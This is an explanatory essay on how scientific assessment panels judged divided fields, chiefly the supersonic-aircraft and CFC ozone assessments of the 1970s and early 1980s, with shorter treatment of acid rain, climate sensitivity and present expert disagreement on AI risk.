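# How scientific assessment bodies worked before their fields agreed: ozone, acid rain, climate and AI risk

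## What a scientific assessment is and what it needs to be believed

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge on a question for people who must make a decision about it. Governments and international organisations commission most of them. The US National Research Council produces more than 200 a year, according to Living Lab Radio. The practice grew quickly between 1970 and 1995, when governments asked panels of scientists whether aircraft exhaust and refrigerant gases would thin the ozone layer, whether smoke from power stations was making lakes acidic, and how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The panels had to answer while scientists still disagreed about the causes and size of these effects.

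Governments now ask experts on artificial intelligence the same kind of questions. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts find the idea implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given the stakes. The report attributes this split to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already recorded much the same division. The ozone, acid rain and climate panels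 also had to give useful judgement while their fields were divided, and enough time has passed to check how they handled it.

### Reviews, research and advice

A committee of the US National Academies, which compared eight assessment processes in 2007, defined assessment as a collective process in which experts review, analyse and synthesise knowledge in response to what its users need to know. This focus on users distinguishes an assessment from a literature review, whose author picks the question and writes mainly for other specialists. If two groups of studies conflict, a reviewer can describe both and stop. An assessment body answers somebody else's question, and its readers have to decide whether to act on the answer, so they also want to know how much weight each group of studies deserves.

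Assessors also differ from researchers in that most of them report no new observations or experiments, though they may learn something by combining results from separate fields. Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science who co-wrote a book on assessments, told Living Lab Radio that this kind of integration "yields new insights". Research on the effects of climate change is a strong example. *Climate change impacts* (Physics Today, 2015) tells a history in which committees are the main actors and no single paper stands out as the founding one.

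Assessment is harder to separate from policy advice. An adviser recommends a course of action, while an assessor describes the likely consequences of each option. Eckley's *Designing effective assessments* describes a 2001 workshop in Copenhagen where some participants wanted recommendations kept out of assessments altogether, while others doubted that anyone could describe a problem for policymakers without hinting at a remedy. One solution is for assessors to set out the consequences of each option already under discussion. Germany went further in the late 1980s by putting scientists and policymakers on the same commission on the atmosphere.

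### From sponsor to release

Every assessment starts with a sponsor, usually a government agency, a legislature or a group of governments, which supplies the mandate and normally the money. The sponsor gives the body a charge, which is the written question and its limits. A charge can be very broad. In the Global Change Research Act of 1990, the US Congress asked for an analysis of effects on farming, energy, water, health and much else, with trends projected 25 to 100 years ahead. The limits can change the answer. The foreword to Eckley's report cites an assessment of the cost to Europe of reducing acidification. The estimated cost was much higher when the analysts did not count slower climate change as a side benefit of burning less fossil fuel.

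Readers judge an assessment's members by their competence and by whom they answer to. Scientists who serve as individuals tend to carry more weight with other scientists than government delegates do. Eckley notes that the International Whaling Commission's procedure and agenda changed once it admitted independent scientists. But European governments negotiating over air pollution, a less bitterly contested field than climate, were content to rely on scientists from their own regulatory agencies.

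During drafting, members divide up the chapters and argue over the wording. They also decide whether and how to tell readers about their disagreements. They can print a range of values, describe rival views next to each other, or attach a minority statement, which is a signed or separately printed text in which some members dissent. Eckley observed that some consensus-based assessments instead leave out issues on which their authors cannot agree. Readers of such a report see only agreement and cannot tell how much the members left out to reach it.

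Reviewers who had no part in the writing then look for errors and omissions. The scale of review varies widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate science, has involved thousands of scientists in its reviews. The first US national assessment of climate impacts, which ran from 1997 to 2000, went through three layers of review after 20 regional workshops.

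The synthesis is the chapter that summarizes the conclusions of the whole assessment body, and most readers rely on it. Its writers choose which findings to put first and which qualifications to keep, so it can give a different impression from the underlying chapters even if every sentence in it is true.

Release is the last step, and its timing matters a lot because a report that appears after a decision is of little use to the people who made it. Authors can also help readers after publication by briefing officials and answering their questions. Experts on European acid rain built a computer model for this purpose, called RAINS, which let users pose their own questions.

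### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, examine why readers act on one report and ignore another, starting with one scientist and one official. The scientist may answer a question the official does not have. Relevance, which the research literature calls salience, is whether the report tells decision-makers what they need to know, in time. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official has to choose whom to believe. That choice depends on credibility, which is whether an audience believes that the findings are technically sound. Few officials can check the chemistry themselves, so they look at who took part, which organisation ran the work and whether anyone's interests seemed to steer it. Legitimacy becomes a concern when there is a second official with different interests. It is whether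 those affected think the process was fair and open to their views.

The same research group used the three terms in a widely read journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and argued that scientific work is more likely to influence action when it has all three qualities.

Many reports have had some but not all of credibility, relevance and legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was a large synthesis of the available science, but its main audience, the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC's organisers put great effort into credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but Cash and colleagues recount that participants from developing countries then began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.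 The IPCC responded by naming co-authors from developing countries on every chapter. According to Eckley, this helped its legitimacy even where the new co-authors did little to shape the text. Studies in India found, however, that decision-makers there still got little from the reports.

Scholars do not fully agree on who judges these qualities. For the National Academies committee, scientific experts judge credibility and everyone with a stake judges legitimacy, whereas Cash's group let any audience judge either. This difference matters in a divided field, where one school of specialists may find a report sound and another may not. In both accounts, the three terms describe what people think of a report. A panel could satisfy every audience and still be wrong, so the older panels' record needs to be checked separately against what scientists later measured. A sponsor also cannot simply pursue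 all three qualities together, since comparative studies have found that steps to raise one often lower another.

### Consensus and two kinds of uncertainty

Open disagreement makes credibility harder to earn. Cash and colleagues point out that people who dislike a report's implications will quote its authors' doubts back at them. Oreskes told Living Lab Radio that after the Second World War scientists began to worry that, unless they spoke with a single voice, the public would conclude that they did not know what they were talking about. She thinks they worried too much, and that candour about what is unknown builds trust. Both observations may hold, because a frank report can win over most of its readers and still give its opponents doubts to quote.

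"Consensus" can mean that all the members of a panel agree to sign a text. It can also mean disciplinary consensus, in which nearly all specialists accept the same answer and build further work on it. A panel can agree on a text without disciplinary consensus, because a dozen people who disagree can all sign a range wide enough to include every one of their estimates.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in an accepted model, as when a critic suspects an error in a laboratory measurement. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right processes. Panels find parameter uncertainty much easier to report, because they can run the model with high and low values and print the spread. Rerunning the model can't reveal a process that nobody has put in, so the printed range can be narrow and still miss the true value.

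### The science of the three problems

Ozone is a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. Sunlight creates it continually by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules (O2) into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to make O3. Other reactions destroy it, and the thickness of the layer depends on the balance. The disputes of the 1970s concerned catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. Call the catalyst X. It may be nitric oxide from an aircraft engine or a chlorine atom from a refrigerant gas:

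X + O3 → XO + O2

XO + O → X + O2

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. X is then free to react again, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. The speed of the second step is k × [XO] × [O], where the brackets stand for concentrations and k is the rate coefficient, a measured number for how fast the reaction runs. Uncertainty about the value of k is parameter uncertainty. If the true k is twice the value in the tables, the step runs twice as fast as calculated at the same concentrations. Leaving out a reaction that binds X or releases it again would be a structural error.

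Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and can travel hundreds of kilometres before it reaches the ground in rain, snow, gas or dust. This is acid deposition, and nitrogen emissions add to it. Whether a lake then becomes acid depends mostly on the ground around it. Water seeping through limestone or deep soil picks up substances that neutralise acid, while thin soil over granite supplies very few. Chemists calculate a lake's acid-neutralising capacity by adding up its dissolved calcium, magnesium, sodium and potassium and subtracting sulphate, nitrate and chloride, all counted by electric charge. Added sulphate lowers this capacity. The lake's pH, a scale on which each unit lower means ten times more acidity, barely moves while some capacity remains, then drops quickly as it runs out. Acid water also washes aluminium out of the soil, and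 aluminium damages the gills of fish. The rate at which rock replaces lost calcium is a parameter in this explanation, but there was also a structural dispute over whether changes in farming and forestry had made the water acid, with sulphur playing only a minor part.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide in the air. The full warming takes decades to centuries to arrive because the oceans warm slowly. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise radiate to space, and a doubling would by itself warm the surface by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks change that figure. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat; melting snow and ice expose darker ground; and clouds may increase or reduce the warming. If f is the fraction of the final warming that comes from feedbacks, the total is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f). The total is 1.5°C if f is 0.2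 and 4.5°C if f is about 0.73. A National Research Council panel published this range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and a second panel confirmed it in 1983. The upper end is so hard to pin down because a given change in f has a larger effect when f is already high. Raising f from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.2°C, whereas raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1°C.

### When specialists came to agree

Specialists seldom agree on a whole field, but they do agree on particular propositions, and somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of agreement. *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (Shwed and Bearman, 2010) uses citations. While a question is open, papers tend to form groups that mostly cite their own side, and these groups become less prominent in the citation network as agreement spreads. According to an article in The Conversation, the study found that climate researchers had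 settled the question of human causation by the early 1990s and had moved on to narrower ones, such as the behaviour of clouds. The article's writers also analysed climate papers themselves and found a strong consensus at the same date.

Critics of the method object that a citation may express either approval or criticism. Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that sorting citations would require the expert judgement they had set out to avoid. Other markers of consensus give later dates. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, points to 1995, when the IPCC found strong evidence of human influence, and to 2004, when popular magazines reported a consensus as news.

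The ozone and acid rain dates rest on field measurements and the later conclusions of expert bodies. These are weaker evidence about a whole specialty than a survey of its literature. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. The following year the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group convened by NASA, attributed the Antarctic loss mainly to man-made chlorine. Much of the evidence on lakes came from the remains of diatoms in lake mud. Diatoms are algae whose species vary with acidity, and their remains showed that sensitive lakes had turned acid after industrialisation. In 1990 a joint British and Scandinavian research programme and a ten-year American one both reported that acid deposition had acidified such lakes. Agreement about damage to forests came more slowly.

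In all three fields at least 18 years passed between the first assessment and broad agreement.

| Field | First assessment | Broad agreement | Evidence for the date of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1970: a US summer study that took up supersonic aircraft | About 1988, that man-made chlorine causes the Antarctic ozone hole | Aircraft measurements of 1987; the Ozone Trends Panel's conclusion |
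| Acid rain | 1972: Sweden's case study for the UN environment conference in Stockholm | About 1990, that acid deposition acidifies sensitive lakes | Diatoms in lake mud; conclusions of the European and American programmes |
| Climate | 1965: a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee | Early 1990s, that human activity is warming the climate | Citation networks and a separate analysis of published papers |

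## Supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer, 1970–1981

In 1970 the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic passenger aircraft and planning for a fleet of 500 to 800. The aircraft would cruise at about 20 kilometres, inside the ozone layer, where air mixes so little between levels that exhaust can stay for a year or more. Congress argued mainly about the cost and the sonic boom. Ozone came up late in the debate, when chemists could not yet explain the natural ozone layer.

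Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, took part in the dispute and looked back on it ten years later in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (1981). He recalls that calculations using oxygen reactions alone gave three to four times as much ozone as instruments measured, so something else had to be destroying it. From 1966, the working explanation was that fragments of water molecules destroyed it. This fitted the observations if two rate coefficients were large enough, but nobody had measured either. On this basis, a Boeing scientist calculated that water vapour from a large supersonic fleet would remove 3.8% of the ozone.

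In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that nitrogen oxides were responsible, at a concentration of only about ten parts per billion. They act through the catalytic cycle described earlier, with nitric oxide (NO) as X and nitrogen dioxide (NO2) as XO. Aircraft exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, so his proposal was relevant to supersonic aircraft.

### The summer study and the Boulder vote

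The first body to examine the question was a one-month summer study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study also covered carbon dioxide, pesticides, mercury and oil spills. Its report, *Man's Impact on the Global Environment* (1970), assumed 500 aircraft flying seven hours a day. The participants had to use the engine maker's calculations of the exhaust because no test measurements existed. They compared the expected amounts with natural levels and concluded that any loss of ozone to water vapour or other exhaust gases "should be insignificant". Johnston quotes a statement from the study that nitrogen oxides "may be neglected" in stratospheric chemistry.

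The participants did worry about the aircraft for other reasons, chiefly the particles and extra cloud they might produce. They wanted the uncertainties resolved before large-scale flights began, and they put nitrogen oxides on the list of substances to monitor. If anyone had acted on that list, the measurements would have tested the participants' dismissal of nitrogen oxides.

On 18 and 19 March 1971 a panel advising the US Department of Commerce met in Boulder, Colorado, to discuss the environmental effects of supersonic aircraft. Most of the discussion of ozone concerned water vapour. According to Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, nobody at the meeting mentioned Crutzen's proposal. Johnston proposed a motion that nitrogen oxides "be regarded as potentially an important variable" in stratospheric chemistry. The panel discussed the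 motion and voted it down. His 1991 account gives the motion a stronger wording, that their effect "may not be neglected", and adds that it was "strongly defeated". Johnston is the source of both versions. In either version, the motion asked the panel to give nitrogen oxides attention and made no claim about the size of their effect.

### From 1.8% to 49%

The panel did have one calculation of the effect in front of it. Two atmospheric scientists, Park and London, had added nitrogen oxides to their paper on water vapour as an afterthought. They found that even a very large increase would reduce ozone by only 1.8%. Johnston knew the chemistry of nitrogen oxides well and noticed that one of their rate coefficients was 10,000 times too large. It belonged to the first of these reactions:

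2NO + O2 → 2NO2

NO2 + sunlight → NO + O

O + O2 → O3

Each time the first reaction occurs, the other two occur twice, so three molecules of ordinary oxygen become two of ozone and the nitric oxide is regenerated. The first reaction is real, but its rate is k × [NO]² × [O2], which is tiny at the low nitric oxide concentrations found in the stratosphere. Because the calculation used a value of k that was 10,000 times too large, it included a powerful source of ozone that does not exist, which hid most of the ozone destruction.

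When Johnston repeated the calculation with the right value, he got a loss of 49%, but he had also changed a second number. For the reaction of ozone with one of the water fragments, he used a new laboratory result that was 5,000 times smaller than the water explanation required, and later experiments showed that it was badly wrong. The famous 49% therefore depended on a new error as well as a correction. It also described an extreme case, because Park and London had raised nitrogen oxides from 5 to 27 parts per billion to allow for exhaust building up along busy routes. Over the whole globe, the fleet would roughly double them.

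Johnston's further calculations that year are a better guide to what he could defend. Nobody could compute how the exhaust would spread, so he tried six assumptions, from a layer one kilometre thick to one of 16 kilometres. The global ozone loss ranged from 3 to 23%, and overall he judged the loss to be 13%, give or take 10. In October 1972, 19 months after the vote in Boulder, Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel had found his conclusions credible.

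### The Climatic Impact Assessment Program

The United States abandoned its supersonic aircraft in 1971, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union were still developing theirs. That autumn Congress told the Department of Transportation to run the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP) and to finish by the end of 1974. Johnston observes that the government, which was now paying for the assessment, had been the main promoter of the American aircraft.

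The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The natural stratosphere of 1974* states that the programme's charge was to assess the impact of future aircraft fleets and other vehicles flying in or through the stratosphere. This went well beyond chemistry, because the programme had to forecast air traffic, measure engine emissions, work out how the exhaust would alter the air, and estimate the damage to crops, health and the economy. *Proceedings of the Third Conference on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program* (Broderick and Hard, 1974) collects 45 invited papers that follow this sequence from engine to economic cost. Another volume in the series, *Propulsion effluents in the stratosphere*, covers only the exhaust.

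Unlike most assessments, CIAP also paid for new research. Its scientists made many of the first measurements of nitrogen compounds at different heights in the stratosphere, and these confirmed Crutzen's proposal. They also compiled a critically reviewed set of rate coefficients for modellers to share. A group at MIT that CIAP supported calculated that a fleet would reduce global ozone by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected place. The programme recommended redesigning engines to emit one-sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

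The final report had 134 pages and 674 pages of appendixes, according to Johnston's review of *The Effects of Stratospheric Pollution by Aircraft*. In *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway accuse those who wrote the report's executive summary of hiding the main finding. According to Shortform's *Causes and Effects of Ozone Depletion*, almost 1,000 scientists worked on CIAP, and in January 1975 they concluded that 500 aircraft would thin the ozone layer by 10 to 20% overall and more over the North Atlantic. By this account, the Department of Transportation wrote the summary, left these figures out, and discussed an aircraft that did not yet exist and would do no harm. The press then attacked the scientists as alarmists, and the public came to believe that supersonic aircraft were safe.

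A second guide to the book, LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, describes the same substitution. The two guides retell a single source, so they do not corroborate each other, and neither offers evidence of the department's motive. Johnston's retrospective does not cover the political history. But the engine recommendation shows how a summary could have been accurate and still misleading. It could truthfully say that aircraft with engines 60 times cleaner might well be harmless, but readers would not realise that the programme expected serious damage from the existing engines unless they knew why it wanted cleaner ones.

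### Four studies of one question

Britain and France, which were building Concorde together, each ran their own study. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Douglass, Carroll and colleagues, 1991) lists the British Committee on Meteorological Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft (COMESA) and a French committee on the consequences of stratospheric flight (COVOS) alongside CIAP. A US National Academy of Sciences committee also reviewed CIAP's work and published its own estimates in 1975.

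Oliver, Bauer and colleagues (1977) compared the two American studies with COMESA in *Aircraft Emissions*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. All three bodies agreed that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft would reduce ozone. For aircraft like Concorde, flying at 17 kilometres, the Academy estimated the largest loss, about six times COMESA's estimate, which was the smallest.

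The spread in the estimates does not prove that COMESA was biased, even though Britain had an aircraft to sell, because defensible technical choices alone could produce large differences. The simplest models represented all air movement by a set of numbers for how fast gases mix upwards and downwards, and experts disagreed about those numbers. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California ran its model with two of the published sets. In both runs it used the rate coefficients, within their quoted errors, that made nitrogen oxides most harmful to ozone. One set of mixing numbers gave an ozone loss of 8% and the other 17%. Readers who saw only one national report would not have known how much depended on such a choice.

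Both American bodies also concluded that ordinary subsonic airliners would deplete ozone, which soon turned out to be doubtful. Thousands of these airliners were already flying, so the conclusion implied a fairly near threat. The bodies' models left out a group of reactions in which nitrogen oxides and methane make ozone, as they do in city smog. When modellers added these reactions, they found that airliners flying between 6 and 14 kilometres either increased ozone or hardly affected it. Johnston and a co-worker had worked out that the net effect of nitrogen oxides changed from making ozone to destroying it at about 13 kilometres. They presented this to a joint meeting of CIAP and the Academy in July 1974, months before CIAP's deadline, but the main models did not yet include it.

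Other inputs to the assessment were also weak. CIAP's planners had assumed that many aircraft would be flying at 2.7 times the speed of sound by 1990, which Oliver and colleagues no longer thought realistic in 1977. The amount of nitric oxide in the exhaust was uncertain too. In one engine test simulating flight at twice the speed of sound, a sampling probe measured 70 parts per million and an optical instrument measured 165.

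### One injection, many answers

From 1972, modellers at Livermore repeatedly calculated how the same standard injection of nitrogen oxides would affect ozone, using the chemistry current at the time. Their record shows how much the result could change. The injection did not represent any particular fleet and went into a layer one kilometre thick, at an altitude of 17 or 20 kilometres. The modellers treated the movement of air the same way throughout the series that Johnston reviewed in 1981, so the changes in the result came from the chemistry and, to some extent, from the way they calculated sunlight.

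| Date of calculation | Calculated change in total ozone | State of the chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss | An early model that Johnston calls primitive |
| 1975 | 10% loss | Knowledge at the end of CIAP |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | Increase | New rate coefficients, above all for HO2 + NO |
| 1981 | About 5% loss (injection at 20 km) | Faster reactions that remove hydroxyl |

The change from loss to gain came mostly from one laboratory measurement. In 1977 Howard and Evenson measured this reaction directly and found that it ran much faster than the CIAP tables had indicated:

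HO2 + NO → OH + NO2

Sunlight then splits the nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom forms ozone. These are the last two steps of the sequence that Park and London had exaggerated, but this time the effect was real. In the model, the region where nitrogen oxides make ozone grew upwards past 20 kilometres, and the ozone gained there outweighed the losses higher up. Modellers had also added chlorine nitrate, a compound that became important because of research on chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that carry chlorine into the stratosphere.

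In 1980 several laboratories reported that hydroxyl (OH) reacts with nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and a related nitrogen compound much faster than earlier tables indicated. These reactions use up hydroxyl. With less of it in the lower stratosphere, the calculated tipping point fell back to between 12 and 14 kilometres, and an injection at 20 kilometres was again predicted to destroy ozone.

In 1976 modellers at Livermore had tried to estimate how wrong they might be by moving the rate coefficients to the ends of their quoted error ranges, for an injection equal to about 4,000 Concordes. With one set of mixing numbers, the result ranged from an 8.1% loss of ozone to a 2.2% gain. Oliver and colleagues printed this range but called the probability of either extreme negligibly small. Within about a year the model's main result was an increase, which had appeared only towards the edge of the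 range. The error ranges covered the doubts that chemists already had about their measurements, but the old value for this reaction contained a mistake they had not suspected.

### Why agreement between models did not settle it

*Recent Developments in the Estimation of Potential Effects of High Altitude Aircraft* (Oliver, Bauer and Wasylkiwskyj, 1978) reviewed three recent modelling studies that agreed with the new answer. All three found that nitrogen oxides would increase ozone at the heights where supersonic aircraft fly. For a moderate fleet of several hundred, the effect on total ozone also seemed to be small and positive. But the studies all used the same new rate coefficient. Their agreement showed that three groups could do the calculation consistently, but it gave no independent evidence that they had the right list of reactions or the right values for the other coefficients.

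The same review warned that the new coefficient had made the models worse at reproducing the natural atmosphere. By 1979 the models were clearly predicting far more nitric acid than aircraft and balloon measurements showed, and most of the excess was below 30 kilometres, where the supersonic fleet would fly. Johnston noted that this and several other errors all suggested the models had too much hydroxyl. The laboratory results of 1980 moved the models towards less hydroxyl, as these errors had suggested.

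Scientists also tested their models against past events that had added nitrogen oxides to the atmosphere. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun created a large amount of them high over the Arctic, and a satellite recorded a clear drop in ozone between 35 and 50 kilometres. Models reproduced the drop fairly well. This was their best test, but it was well above the height that mattered for the aircraft. Nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 had put nitrogen oxides into the lower stratosphere, closer to the aircraft's altitude, and one calculation gave a maximum ozone loss of 4% in 1963. The long ozone record from Arosa in Switzerland showed so much natural variation that scientists could neither confirm nor rule out a change of that size.

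### Grounds for an inquiry and proof of harm

In his 1981 retrospective, Johnston wrote that the dispute had confused two uses of science, justifying an environmental study and proving an effect. Scientists may be able to do the first long before they can do the second. In 1971 he had argued that if nitrogen oxides were the main natural destroyer of ozone, then a fleet that would roughly double them was a legitimate concern. This argument required estimates of the natural amount and of the exhaust, but not a model of the future stratosphere. By 1980 observations had confirmed the premise, showing that nitrogen oxides between 15 and 45 kilometres were destroying ozone at about 60% of the rate at which sunlight produced it. The argument held up even as the Livermore result changed from ozone loss to ozone gain and back to loss.

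People had made the same argument about water vapour in 1970, but its premise failed because the two rate coefficients, unmeasured at the time, turned out to be about ten times too small. Johnston still considers the argument a sound reason for a study, given what chemists knew then. This is a low standard. A plausible premise can justify paying for research even if it later proves false, but it would be a poor basis for banning an aircraft.

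He thought that nobody in 1970 or in 1981 could prove a large supersonic fleet safe or unsafe. Congress had set CIAP a deadline, so the programme reported the science of 1974, whether or not scientists regarded the case as proven. He defended this because a decision with a deadline can only use what people know by then. CIAP closed on schedule in 1975, and very little research on aircraft and ozone followed, just as the calculated effect on ozone was about to change sign.

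Johnston expected a clear answer within another ten years. In 1991 he and his colleagues reported that Livermore's figure for the standard injection had returned to about its value at the end of CIAP, but that models were still not good enough to determine at what altitude between 14 and 19 kilometres large emissions would be safe. Prather and Watson, who introduced that review, called CIAP's assessment inconclusive in hindsight. Only 13 Concordes were flying, too few to test any of the predictions. In its later report, *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, the IPCC still expected supersonic emissions in the stratosphere to reduce ozone.

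## Rival national assessments of chlorofluorocarbons, 1974–1984

In June 1974, six months before CIAP's deadline, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigeration and spray cans, also threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are very unreactive, and chemists knew of nothing in the lower atmosphere that would destroy much of them. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases must therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone through the catalytic cycle described earlier, with Cl as X and ClO as XO. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives their forecast as an ozone loss of 7 to 13% over the next hundred years.

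The CFC industry already existed, unlike the large supersonic fleet. In 1973 companies outside the Soviet bloc made about 770,000 tonnes of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, 11% more than the year before. The United States accounted for about half of the total.

In January 1975 two federal councils set up the Interagency Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS). Its members were officials from agencies that did the research or might have to regulate CFCs, and they had about five months. IMOS's *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975) called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern". The task force thought most uses that let the gases escape would have to end unless new evidence removed that concern. This put the burden of proof on anyone who believed CFCs were harmless. The task force also named two discoveries that would undermine the calculations: a large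 unknown process that removes chlorine, or so much natural chlorine in the stratosphere that the industrial share hardly mattered.

But they left the decision to the National Academy of Sciences, which already had a study under way. If the Academy confirmed their view, they said, agencies should start drafting restrictions, which could take effect by January 1978.

### One panel for the chemistry, one committee for the advice

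The Academy assigned the chemistry and the advice to separate bodies. A Panel on Atmospheric Chemistry, under Herbert Gutowsky of the University of Illinois, estimated how much ozone CFCs would destroy. Its parent committee, under the statistician John Tukey of Princeton and Bell Laboratories, considered how the loss would affect climate, living things and human health, and what the government should do about it. Some people sat on both. The reports came out together on 13 September 1976, and the committee reprinted the panel's findings as a chapter of its own report (Kaufman 1977, *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences*), so readers could distinguish the estimate from the judgement about action.

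The panel calculated that if releases continued at the 1973 rate, the ozone layer would eventually lose about 7%, with half of that loss taking roughly 50 years. It was fairly certain that the eventual loss lay between 2 and 20%. Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* lists the sources of this uncertainty. Errors in seven rate coefficients could spread the answer over a fivefold range. Treating the whole atmosphere as a single vertical column added a threefold range, and the handling of sunlight-driven reactions and the measurements of natural gases each added a twofold range. Multiplied together, these ranges would span a factor of 60, but independent errors rarely all go in the same direction. Combining them as independent errors gives a factor of about nine, close to the tenfold spread between 2 and 20%.

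The panel warned that its range made no allowance for reactions that nobody had yet recognised as essential, or for an undiscovered process removing CFCs near the ground. It had just seen how much an overlooked compound could matter. Chlorine monoxide and nitrogen dioxide can combine:

ClO + NO2 → ClONO2

The product, chlorine nitrate, temporarily takes one molecule out of the chlorine cycle and another out of the nitrogen cycle. Its importance depends on how long it survives. During the study, Rowland, Molina and a colleague found that ultraviolet light breaks it up much less readily than chemists had expected. Adding chlorine nitrate to the panel's calculations reduced the predicted ozone loss by a factor of about 1.85. Without it, the estimate would have been about 13%. Nobody had yet detected the compound in the stratosphere. Rowland and Molina had raised the original alarm, and the whole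 field probably gained credibility because they also supplied evidence that the loss would be smaller.

Tukey's committee thought some regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but it advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements. The government should then restrict CFCs selectively if an eventual ozone loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility. The manufacturers also wanted a two-year delay, but Tukey pointed out that they wanted the full two years whatever happened, while his committee had set two years as the maximum.

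The committee justified the wait by estimating how much harm it would do. According to the magazine Resources, it calculated that halving releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1%. The delay might cause up to five extra deaths a year, more than a century later. This calculation assumed the central estimate of 7% for the eventual ozone loss. If the effect of the delay grows in proportion to the eventual loss, it would be nearly three times as large at 20%, or about half a per cent of the ozone layer. The committee could therefore recommend a short delay without knowing which end of its range was right. A long delay would have been harder to defend, because IMOS expected ozone to keep falling for about a decade after releases stopped and to need as long as a century or more to recover.

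### The American aerosol ban

The task force met eight days after the reports appeared. Its members decided that the Academy had substantiated their own preliminary findings and voted unanimously that agencies should begin rule-making. The Food and Drug Administration soon proposed a ban on CFCs in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a phase-out of the non-essential uses it regulated, mainly in pesticide sprays. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious.

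The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and Reason credits the ban to an environmentalist campaign. The agencies had started writing rules earlier than Tukey's committee advised, but the work took long enough that the ban arrived roughly when both the committee and the task force had said restrictions might be due. The ban did not depend on a precise forecast. Non-essential sprays such as deodorants and hair products accounted for more than half of worldwide releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1%. Substitutes existed, although hydrocarbon propellants catch fire easily and pumps give a coarser spray. Many Americans had already changed their habits. World use fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, and all of that drop was in the United States.

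### From 7% to 16.5%, then to about 6%

A new Academy panel, under Harold Schiff of York University in Toronto, more than doubled the estimate in 1979. Its model gave a loss of 18.6% for continued releases at the 1977 rate, and the panel lowered this to 16.5% to allow for some destruction of CFCs in the lower atmosphere and for their greenhouse effect. Much of the rise came from the 1977 measurement of HO2 + NO. The reaction makes hydroxyl, and hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, a compound in which it is harmless to ozone:

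OH + HCl → H2O + Cl

The same laboratory result that made supersonic aircraft look safe therefore made CFCs look worse.

Schiff's panel also went further than Gutowsky's in expressing its doubts as probabilities. *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980), a bulletin of the United Nations Environment Programme, summarises them. The panel put the chance of a loss below 5% at one in 40, and gave the same chance to a loss above 28%. It then used professional judgement to allow for a missing reaction or a badly wrong rate coefficient, and still put the chance of a loss between 9 and 24% at three in four. Gutowsky's panel had left this structural uncertainty out of its range in 1976. It had hoped that two years of vigorous research would narrow the range from tenfold to four- or fivefold. After three years the range was nearly sixfold, and its central value was very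 different.

In the spring of 1981 the EPA, which had to report to Congress every two years, asked the Academy for an update. According to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), a five-member committee on chemistry and physics commissioned papers from six consultants, had other scientists review them, and took extra time to consider an international workshop's findings. One consultant, Ralph Cicerone of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, put the eventual ozone loss at "perhaps 6 percent" for releases at the 1975 rate. This was his own view and did not bind the committee. The estimate was lower mostly because of the faster hydroxyl-removing reactions that had also changed the aircraft forecasts. With less hydroxyl, less chlorine was active below 30 kilometres, and the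 models agreed better with measurements there.

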